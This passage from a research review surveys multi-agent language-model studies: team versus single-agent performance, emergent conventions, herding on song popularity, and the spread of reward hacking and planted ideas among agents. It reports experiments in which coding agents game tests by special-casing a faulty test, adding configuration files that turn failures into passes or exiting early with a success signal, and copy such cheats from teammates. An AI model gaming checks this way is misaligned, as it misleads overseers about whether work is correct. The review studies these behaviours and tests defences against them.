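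The kernel project shows both a benefit and a drawback of such chains. The supervisor assigned one agent only to debug a particular matrix multiplication and barred it from the main program, while a second agent improved everything else and made the kernel 44% faster. The first agent concluded that its problem was a dead end, but two teams later an agent got the multiplication working with a method that an earlier team had recommended. Three successive teams had ignored that recommendation, which was in the earlier team's own report and not in the shared notes.

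### Teams and single agents on a fixed budget

Agents behave differently in groups than alone. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different language models in a group chat with a project to plan, and also ran each one alone. In the groups, 64.3% of messages showed at least one of five behavioural traits, such as leading or agreeing, compared with 4.2% in isolation. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an agent on its own has nobody to agree with. The difference in technical detail is more informative, because an agent can provide it without an audience. It appeared in 39% of group messages and only 4% of solitary ones. El Kandoussi did not measure whether the groups planned their projects any better.

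In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how well nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, a program simply joined the agents' answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned and checked work, decentralised teams debated among themselves, and hybrid teams did both. The researchers used the same tools and prompts throughout and divided one reasoning budget among a team's members.

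| Benchmark | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
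| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average effect of using a team was −0.3%, which hides this variation. Financial questions are easy to divide. One agent can read regulatory news while another studies company filings and a third assesses operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and finished. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

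Communication also used up the budget. Each trial had about 4,800 reasoning tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Lone agents took 7.2 turns on average and hybrid teams took 44.3, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for a lone agent and 110 for a team. However, the matched budget seems to cover reasoning but leave out many of the tokens used for communication, which would favour the teams. Hybrid teams succeeded about as often as lone agents but had only a fifth as many successes per thousand tokens, so they must have used nearly five times as many tokens in total.

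Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, but the evidence for this threshold weakens under stricter analysis. They test it with an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents, which has a p-value of 0.004 in the basic analysis. The interaction is only suggestive after they correct for testing many terms, and it is not significant once they allow for results from the same benchmark being related. Office tasks are also an exception to the threshold, since decentralised teams improved slightly on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

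### The case for a single agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full context available to one agent, and $M$ the messages that agents in a team pass on. If the messages are computed from $C$, then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

Processing a text cannot add information about the answer, and a summary may lose some. An ideal reader of the full context would therefore do at least as well as one who sees only the messages.

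Tran and Kiela tested four models on questions that require several linked facts, giving single agents and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% correct, debating teams 38.0% and teams that worked in sequence 37.6%. The single agent was best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. There the sequential teams led by 36.4% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because so few tokens allow no useful reasoning. They also found that a single call to Gemini 2.5 often produced much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while a team's several calls produced more, so a nominally equal budget can favour the team.

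One agent can sometimes also take over a team's specialisation. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes converting a team's roles into a library of skills for a single agent, which then performs nearly as well as the team and uses far fewer tokens. This works until the library holds too many easily confused skills.

The inequality assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of its context and that everything in the messages was already in that context. Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams will catch up as a single agent's use of its context gets worse. The second assumption is false if, for example, ten agents each run their own experiments, because their messages then contain results that none of them had at the start. A single agent could run the same experiments, but it would need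 more time and a context large enough to hold the results.

### Where teams do better

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied tasks of this kind in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They chose 12 problems where a program can score every attempt, including GPU kernels, formal mathematics and a browser exploit. Each agent ran Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours. Some worked alone, and others in teams of ten that shared a forum and had no manager or assigned roles. Wang and colleagues compared collaborating agents with the same number of independent ones and gave every agent a full budget, whereas Kim and colleagues had divided one agent's budget among several.

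The clearest result comes from a task in formal mathematics. The best of 100 agents working alone scored 19.0 out of 100, while teams of ten averaged 23.2 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. On a machine-learning task, teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1. Teams of ten had this kind of advantage on eight of the 12 tasks. Since both sides had ten agents and the same time, the difference must come from what the agents shared.

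Wang and colleagues explain the results with a short formula. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ independent attempts is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On the machine-learning task, agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about $52.1 + 11.8 \times 2.51 = 81.7$. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about $79.0 + 8.5 \times 1.54 = 92.1$. The formula predicts a 12.7% advantage for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. Collaboration raised the mean by more than enough to make up for having fewer attempts. The formula works less well where many runs fail or reach a ceiling, and it predicted the wrong winner on three of the 12 tasks.

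On the one task where Wang and colleagues compared the two, adding a second agent helped more than giving one agent more time. Doubling a single agent's session from 6 to 12 hours raised the mean score from 52.0 to 52.7, whereas two agents working together for 6 hours raised it by 5.4 points at the same cost. A stronger model competed better with the teams. Teams of the small model won on four of the eight tasks where they were compared with five runs of the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price.

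Cao and colleagues also found that their reorganising team outperformed a single agent on the same token budget. The kernel written by a single Claude Code agent reached 51% of the speed of an expert-written one, while the team's reached 74%. With a larger budget, the team's kernel was 1.21 times as fast as the expert's. They ran each system only twice and reported the better run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

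The single-agent objection therefore fails for difficult, open-ended searches in which agents can explore separately and a reliable test identifies real progress. It holds up well for questions that fit in one context and for tasks whose steps must be done in order. In principle, one model could reproduce a team by playing each member in turn, with a separate context for each and a shared forum. But this would still be a team, only slower, and its results would still depend on what passed between the contexts.

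### Size and structure

Adding agents to a team does not always improve its results. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, scores fell on all four tasks when a single team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents tended to copy a teammate's success. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good solutions, but in a large team all the agents soon work on the same one. The largest teams ran only one to five times per task, and their forum's index listed only new and unread posts, which may have lowered their scores. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) describes a safeguard against early convergence, in which each agent claims a numbered folder and declares an approach that differs from those already taken.

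The best team size also depends on the model. When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. According to *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams using models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters performed worse as agents were added. With models of about 70 billion parameters, performance dropped sharply on reasoning tasks once teams exceeded the best size, but held up better on knowledge tasks.

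Whether a manager helps seems to depend on what else connects the workers. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator, and on three tasks the managed teams did worse than both forum teams and independent agents at every budget. Workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could learn of each other's findings only through it. The kernel project had a shared store of code and notes as well as a supervisor, which may be why the supervisor did not cause the same bottleneck. Nobody has tested that explanation by keeping the same supervisor and adding or removing the shared store.

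Samway and colleagues studied which work a lead agent should delegate. Their agents had to reconstruct a program from its documentation and a working copy whose source code they could not see. Teams outscored single agents but cost three to seven times as much, so this was not an equal-budget comparison. Delegating only the planning, which here meant probing how the program behaved, scored the same as delegating every stage, at half the cost. Cheap models were useful as planners, but when they did the programming, the team scored lower than the strong lead working alone. Adding planners kept improving the result, but adding programmers or testers beyond four did not help. On another benchmark, which supplied the program's outline in advance, delegating the programming worked best.

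### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in 1,642 recorded runs of seven multi-agent frameworks, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. It identified 14 kinds of failure. Of the failures, 44.2% were problems with the system's design or specification, 32.3% were misalignment between agents, and 23.5% were inadequate checking. The models were from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, so current systems probably fail less often.

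Several of the failures in the largest group, such as disobeying the task or repeating a step, can also happen to a single agent, so these percentages do not show how much harm interaction does. The labels are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that language models used as judges can assign different causes to the same failed run, even when they are given identical definitions.

Kim and colleagues compared the errors made by single agents and by teams. Single agents left out a needed fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, and centralised teams in 8.3%. Teams also made errors that a single agent cannot, such as misreading another agent's message or taking on conflicting tasks. These occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

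Most of these experiments use agents that work for one user and share an orchestrator or a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* examines agents that serve different people and keep private information. Some of the older failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur in this setting, but it also produces failures not found in the others. For example, a team may include an agent with an ability it needs, but the other agents may never find out, or may find out only if someone happens to word the request the right way.

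## How does behaviour spread from agent to agent?

Arbitrary names, song recommendations and cheating have spread through groups of agents whose weights stayed fixed. In each case, one agent's output entered another's context and changed what the second agent did next.

The same text can influence an agent in several ways. It can be evidence, as when 50 recommendations suggest that a song is good. It can be an example, because language models readily reuse solutions that appear in their context. It can also be permission, if it indicates what the people or programs in charge will accept. To find out which of these explains an agent's behaviour, researchers have to change one detail of the text at a time.

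### Conventions

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied agents playing the naming game. At each step, a program picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent's context listed its last five interactions and their results. The prompt did not mention a wider population, and agents earned points only for matching their current partner.

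Populations of 24 agents nevertheless settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with the older Llama 2. Populations of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

In tests with two names, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its choice 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Mathematical models had already shown that simple agents of this general kind reach consensus. The classic model's curve fits the language models' results well.

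More surprisingly, populations usually settled on the name M, although agents showed no clear preference for it at first. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The average was still near half after one interaction, at 48.7%, but rose to 56.3% after two. The agents treated mirror-image histories differently. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M in 84.8% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q in only 45.1%. Agents that met M more often then used it more often.

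Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that appears even when individuals are unbiased. That is true of individuals with an empty memory, but the figures above come from questioning one model about different histories. A test of a single agent can therefore reveal the asymmetry if it includes the right histories. Interactions in the population produce those histories and then amplify the small preference they trigger.

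Committed agents, which always play the same name, can also overturn a convention. The researchers added them to populations that had already settled on the other name. Laboratory experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can change a convention. For language models, the required share ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Overturning the favoured name took more committed agents than overturning the weaker one. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker name switched to the favoured one without any committed agents.

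Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may be repeating what they learned in training. They showed 14 models the rules of the game. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that the models they questioned all identified the game as one against a single opponent. If every pair kept the first name that worked, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. A memorised strategy would also not explain why a minority can reverse a settled convention.

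The reply is convincing about collective bias and tipping points. Convergence itself is weaker evidence of anything new, because the experimenters rewarded matching. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out more generally that the outcomes of such simulations follow largely from the payoffs the experimenter chose. But the outcomes also depend on the model. In a game the paper describes, groups of twelve agents could give resources to one another, and over ten generations cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents.

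### Herding on popularity

Agents can also converge when they gain nothing by agreeing. In the Music Lab experiment (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people sample 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Where people could see earlier download counts, the songs' success was more unequal and harder to predict. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 168,480 agents based on 13 models.

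Each agent had a persona with demographic details and favourite genres. The agents saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each model, the 1,440 agents in one "independent" world saw no information about others' choices. In another eight worlds of 720 agents, the agents saw the running recommendation count next to each title, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In eight more, they saw the counts with the titles sorted by count (strong influence).

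A song's share of recommendations in the independent world measured its intrinsic appeal to that model. The researchers then calculated how far each influenced world departed from those shares:

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is song $i$'s share in the influenced world and $q_i$ its share in the independent one. The result, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more.

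All 13 models herded under both weak and strong influence. Their average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models without built-in reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Models with higher scores on a standard capability index generally herded less.

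For 12 of the 13 models under weak influence, and all 13 under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its intrinsic appeal did. Parallel worlds with the same songs and model therefore ended up with different hits.

Human crowds partly corrected themselves. The correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.633 in the first half of the experiment to 0.773 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among language models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. One likely reason is that agents treated each recommendation as separate evidence, even though a recommendation adds little information if the agent that made it was following earlier ones.

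Under this design, popularity also strongly influenced what agents read. An agent that chose four titles out of 48 could not recommend the other 44, however good they were. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents assess 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main patterns remained.

The comparison with people is only approximate. People listened to real bands, chose how many songs to sample and downloaded what they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and always assessed four songs. People also favour the top of a list, which most of the models did not do when they saw no counts. Some of the human herding under strong influence may have come from the order of the list rather than the counts, in which case the comparison understates the difference between people and agents. Measuring that difference would require a human experiment with the same songs and procedure.

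### Cheating among coding agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents also copy behaviour that, unlike herding on songs, their instructions forbid. The behaviour was reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, with designs and main analyses fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents. This total counts each agent once per round, and about 80% of it comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

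Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail that test. Agents were instructed not to write special code for particular test inputs and not to change the tests. If the task was impossible, they were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if, for example, its program recognised the faulty test's input and returned the wrong answer the test expected.

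Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that worked for three rounds with a shared record. The record listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was empty.

Most of this apparently spontaneous cheating came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did. Agents could therefore start cheating without a bad example or contact with a teammate.

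Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures come from live teams, where Vaid did not control who saw a cheat, and teams without one may have had problems that were harder to cheat on. He therefore planted cheats in other experiments:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
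|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For gpt-5.6-luna, the rise from 44% to 96% is a better measure of contagion than the contrast between 7% and 94%. The starting rate of 44% matches what the acceptance sentence produced by itself, so a teammate's cheat accounts for the rise. For gpt-4.1, nearly all of the cheating came after exposure to a teammate's cheat.

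In Vaid's tests, every OpenAI model and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, cheated more after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases instead of copying the cheat.

Most of the effect disappeared with the conversation context, as one would expect when the weights have not changed. When agents kept their context and moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

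### Labels, reviewers and warnings

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked "rejected", though they copied identical code more often when it was marked "accepted". Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer protected the team's output by approving only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat there, 59 cheated anyway.

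Warnings from honest agents worked better, if they came in time and in the right place. In a record without labels, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat. After a teammate used the team chat to name the faulty test and repeat the rule, only 18 did. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

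Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission had a label. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and agents with none in 2%.

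Some agents in the networks may have cheated in response to failure rather than because they saw a neighbour cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had seen no cheating. Cheating may also spread through a network on one problem but not on another, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

### A different ranking of models

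In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) began with agents that had learned to cheat in training. The researchers trained small open models on documents about how the testing software works, then rewarded them for passing its tests. The Qwen source agent mostly learned to add a configuration file that changes failing results into passes, while the Gemma one mostly learned to end the test program early with a signal that reports success. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed test system and failed a stricter one.

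Other models then saw passing submissions that one of these agents had written for different problems, and tried to solve a new problem. The table gives the share that hacked after seeing ten such examples. The last column gives the share that hacked while revising their code, counting only agents that failed at first and received error messages.

| Model | Configuration file | Early exit | Configuration file, after failing |
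|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Here a Claude model copied the most and an OpenAI model almost never did, the reverse of Vaid's result. However, the experiments tested different model versions, and Claude Opus 5 already copied far less than Opus 4.7. The cheats also differed. Vaid's agents had to write special code for a specific faulty test, while a configuration file looks like ordinary test equipment that any project might reuse. Circumstances matter even for the same model, so a single experiment can't establish how well a model resists copying. In the last column, GPT-5.5 seemed immune until its own attempts failed.

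A low rate can also have different causes, because an agent must be both able and willing to use a hack in order to copy it. Hu and colleagues suggest that some weaker models may score near zero because they cannot recognise or implement the hack. That does not explain Claude Opus 5.5's results in Vaid's experiments, where it identified and reported the faulty test every time.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when hacks should spread along a chain of agents, each of which sees $k$ passing submissions from the agent before. Suppose a small fraction $x$ of those submissions are hacks. The chance that an agent sees one is then about $kx$. If it hacks with probability $\theta_1$ after seeing one, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability $u_0$, the fraction of hacks among the next passing submissions is about $\mathcal{R}x$, where

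$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}$$

$\mathcal{R}$ plays the same role as the factor $g$ in the earlier example of errors in a shared file. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.63 if agents solve 80% of problems honestly, and hacks die out. If agents solve only 25% honestly, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and hacks multiply, because there are few honest solutions to dilute them. The estimated $\mathcal{R}$ exceeded 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems when comments in the code justified the hack.

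In those chains, the justifications became more common and more persuasive from one agent to the next. Qwen3 235B agents that had failed at first were far more likely to adopt the early-exit hack from the sixth Gemini agent's code than from the original source. Between 8.5% and 16.1% adopted it from the original, depending on the number of examples, compared with 65.0% to 82.8% from the sixth agent. The hack was the same in both cases, though the sixth agent's code may also have differed in ways other than its justifications.

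Hacks also spread between agents in different roles. When the Qwen source agent wrote only a plan in ordinary language, every model tested as a programmer sometimes turned it into a working hack. Some orchestrators didn't hack themselves but assigned more work to a hacking agent because of its high pass rate. Separate verifiers blocked most hacks, but most verifiers were more likely to let one through when shown that the code had passed the tests.

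### A norm or a working method?

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as a sign of what the group tolerates, as people do when they see others break a rule. Or they may copy the code only because it works when every honest solution fails.

His experiments allow a rough separation. They all used gpt-5.6-luna, though the rows below come from different experiments and are only approximately comparable.

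| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty record, no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Acceptance sentence only | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat, with no label or acceptance sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat with a label but no acceptance sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| A cheat with the acceptance sentence but no label | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| A cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

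Showing agents a cheat alone raised the cheating rate from 6% to 64%, which suggests that the method matters a great deal. But the acceptance sentence raised it to 44% without showing any method, so agents could often invent a cheat and had been holding back. Their response to warnings also suggests that they cared about more than passing the test, since the copied code still passes after a warning.

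Permission therefore matters too, but it seems to come more from the grading system than from the group. The acceptance sentence describes how the system grades work and does not mention teammates' behaviour. When the cheater endorsed its own method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 without the message. Seeing a teammate cheat had some effect, but most agents copied the cheat without it. All 84 copied the code when it was attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt.

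Vaid also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on Llama 3.1 8B's activations to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 corresponds to working alone and 1 to being told that cheating is permitted, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61) and an unlabelled one scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The difference fits the permission account, but it is weak evidence because the intervals overlap and the model is much smaller than the one used in most of the experiments.

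*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how agents respond to news about another company. The agents bought office supplies under a regulation that required certified vendors, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Every agent could already see how to break the rule, so the news could not teach it how to do so. Under weak enforcement, mentioning that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. News that a peer had escaped an audit had less effect, and significantly reduced compliance in only two of twelve models. Others' outcomes also gave the agents information about the likely penalty, so their response does not establish that they had learned a social norm.

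Agents have done poorly in direct tests of norm learning. In *Reading the Room* (2026), agents had to learn arbitrary customs to join a group that helped only those who followed them. The agents copied behaviour without working out whether it was a norm, even when unnecessary copying was penalised. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so because they infer that the actions are expected, and they copy less when there is another explanation. *NormGym* (2026) reports that agents learned about unfamiliar norms from their own violations but not from other agents' violations or compliance.

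These results are consistent with Vaid's if his agents mainly learned what the grader would accept. In that case, "norm" is a misleading name for what spread, and removing the cheat from the record and correcting the grader should help more than trying to change the group's apparent opinion.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

Agents also pass on ideas that don't help with their task. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt that made it believe in a cause and try to spread it. This agent could only send private messages. The causes included whale welfare, the welfare of AI systems, the global dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. The researchers had another model rewrite the prompts over several generations and kept the versions that spread best.

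An agent counted as infected only if it clearly advocated the cause in its own memory file. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that were supposed to be programming discussed whales at length and set up a project to preserve whale sounds. Memory files also let an idea survive when the software wiped an agent's context.

Harmful ideas generally spread less than benign ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. Ideas rarely spread beyond the first teammate when the infected agent could contact only one. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. This worked much better than Vaid's chat warnings did after the system had accepted a cheat. One plausible reason is that a cheat helps an agent complete its assigned task,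 whereas an enthusiasm for whales distracts it from that task.

### When no common pattern forms

Shared context does not always lead to imitation. Auber (2026), in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, gave 25 agents a shared canvas on which each controlled a square of 20 by 20 pixels. Each agent received a description of the whole canvas and was asked to do something together with the others. No score or goal favoured any picture. Groups of people using the same tool often develop common forms. In one class of young children, a child drew a small house and the others soon filled the canvas with copies.

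Instead, each agent drew an elaborate design and justified it at length, and the result was a collage with no overall pattern. Auber attributes this to the agents' unlimited capacity for description, which meant they never had to simplify what they saw. He then limited how many words an agent could use to describe the canvas, and told any agent that exceeded the limit to copy a neighbour. Simple shared forms soon appeared.

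The second result provides little evidence about spontaneous imitation, because the agents had been told to imitate. The illustrated session also had only nine agents, and Auber describes his experiments as exploratory. The first result is more useful as a contrast with the other cases. The naming game rewarded agents for matching, the song lists drew attention to popular titles, and honest programmers could not pass the faulty tests. On the canvas, an agent could see everyone else's work but had no particular reason to use it.

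Groups can even become more varied. El Kandoussi compared agents' profiles on five behavioural traits in group chats, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two profiles have the same proportions. Groups of different models averaged 0.56, while groups of copies of one Llama model averaged 0.85. Copies of a model would probably resemble one another without any contact, so this difference does not measure imitation. Small changes in context also affected similarity when the models stayed the same. Replacing neutral labels such as "Agent-A" with the models' real names raised the mixed groups' similarity to 0.77, and removing the two-line system prompt raised it to 0.89.

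## How does the environment shape what agents do together?

The agents that wrote Carlini's compiler never messaged each other, but they kept overwriting each other's fixes until he changed the tests. An environment feeds the effects of an agent's actions back to it, passes traces of them to other agents, and determines what agents need and when they can act. Changing any of these can change how a group behaves, even if its models stay the same.

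### Feedback from an agent's own results

Suppose an agent writes posts for a company and sees how many people respond to each one before writing the next. If angry posts get more responses, the agent may write angrier ones, although nobody asked for anger and its weights have not changed. Pan and colleagues described this kind of drift in 2024 and called it in-context reward hacking. An agent that keeps revising its output to improve a measured result can also increase harmful side effects that the measure doesn't cover. A test of a single post would miss the drift because it depends on the results of earlier posts.

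Later work found the same problem in other loops. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes systems in which one model both writes drafts and judges them. The scores can rise while the drafts move away from what the user wanted, because the model learns to exploit its own weaknesses as a judge. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to revise code over several turns, gave models feedback from faulty tests. These models had no teammate to copy, unlike those in Vaid's teams, but even recent ones often changed their code to satisfy the faulty tests. Adding faulty feedback to the training prevented only some of this.

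Forecasts can create a similar loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines performative prediction as prediction that can change the outcome being predicted. Typically, a developer fits a model to data and deploys it, people react, and the developer refits the model to the changed data. In an agent's feedback loop, the context changes instead of the weights.

For example, suppose an agent forecasts the share of drivers who will use a bridge, and some drivers avoid the bridge if the forecast is high. If the forecast is $x_t$, let the actual share be $0.8 - 0.6x_t$. The agent uses each day's result as the next day's forecast:

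$$x_{t+1} = 0.8 - 0.6x_t$$

If the forecast says 80% of drivers will use the bridge, 32% do. A forecast of 32% the next day leads to 61%, and a forecast of 61% the day after leads to about 44%. Each day the gap between bridge use and 50% is 0.6 times what it was the day before, so bridge use settles at 50%, where the forecast is correct. If drivers reacted so strongly that this multiplier exceeded 1, the gap would grow instead.

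*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect the outcome, but that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail may cause the withdrawals that make it fail. A forecast that the bank is safe might have been equally accurate, but an agent rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to choose that forecast instead.

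### Traces in a shared store

Biologists studying how termites build nests introduced the term stigmergy for coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an ant that, on its way back from food, leaves a chemical trail that later ants follow and strengthen. According to *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), the theorist Francis Heylighen identified four components: an agent, a medium, a trace and a rule that links traces to later actions. For language-model agents, the medium may be a code repository, a document or a queue of tasks. The rule is the way the model responds when the trace enters its context.

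*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use such traces without knowing that other agents existed. In each run, four agents received short arithmetic tasks and access to a store where they could save and read values. The prompt described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and did not mention anyone else.

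Two of the tasks depended on each other. In one run, an agent had to add the digits of 861298 and multiply the sum by a value called C_A, which its task did not supply. Another agent could calculate C_A from the digits of 659838 but lacked the first agent's sum. Both found the store empty and saved their results. They then looked again, read each other's entries and submitted the correct answer, 34 × 39 = 1,326.

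| Model | Runs in which an agent read another's entry | Runs in which both agents were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
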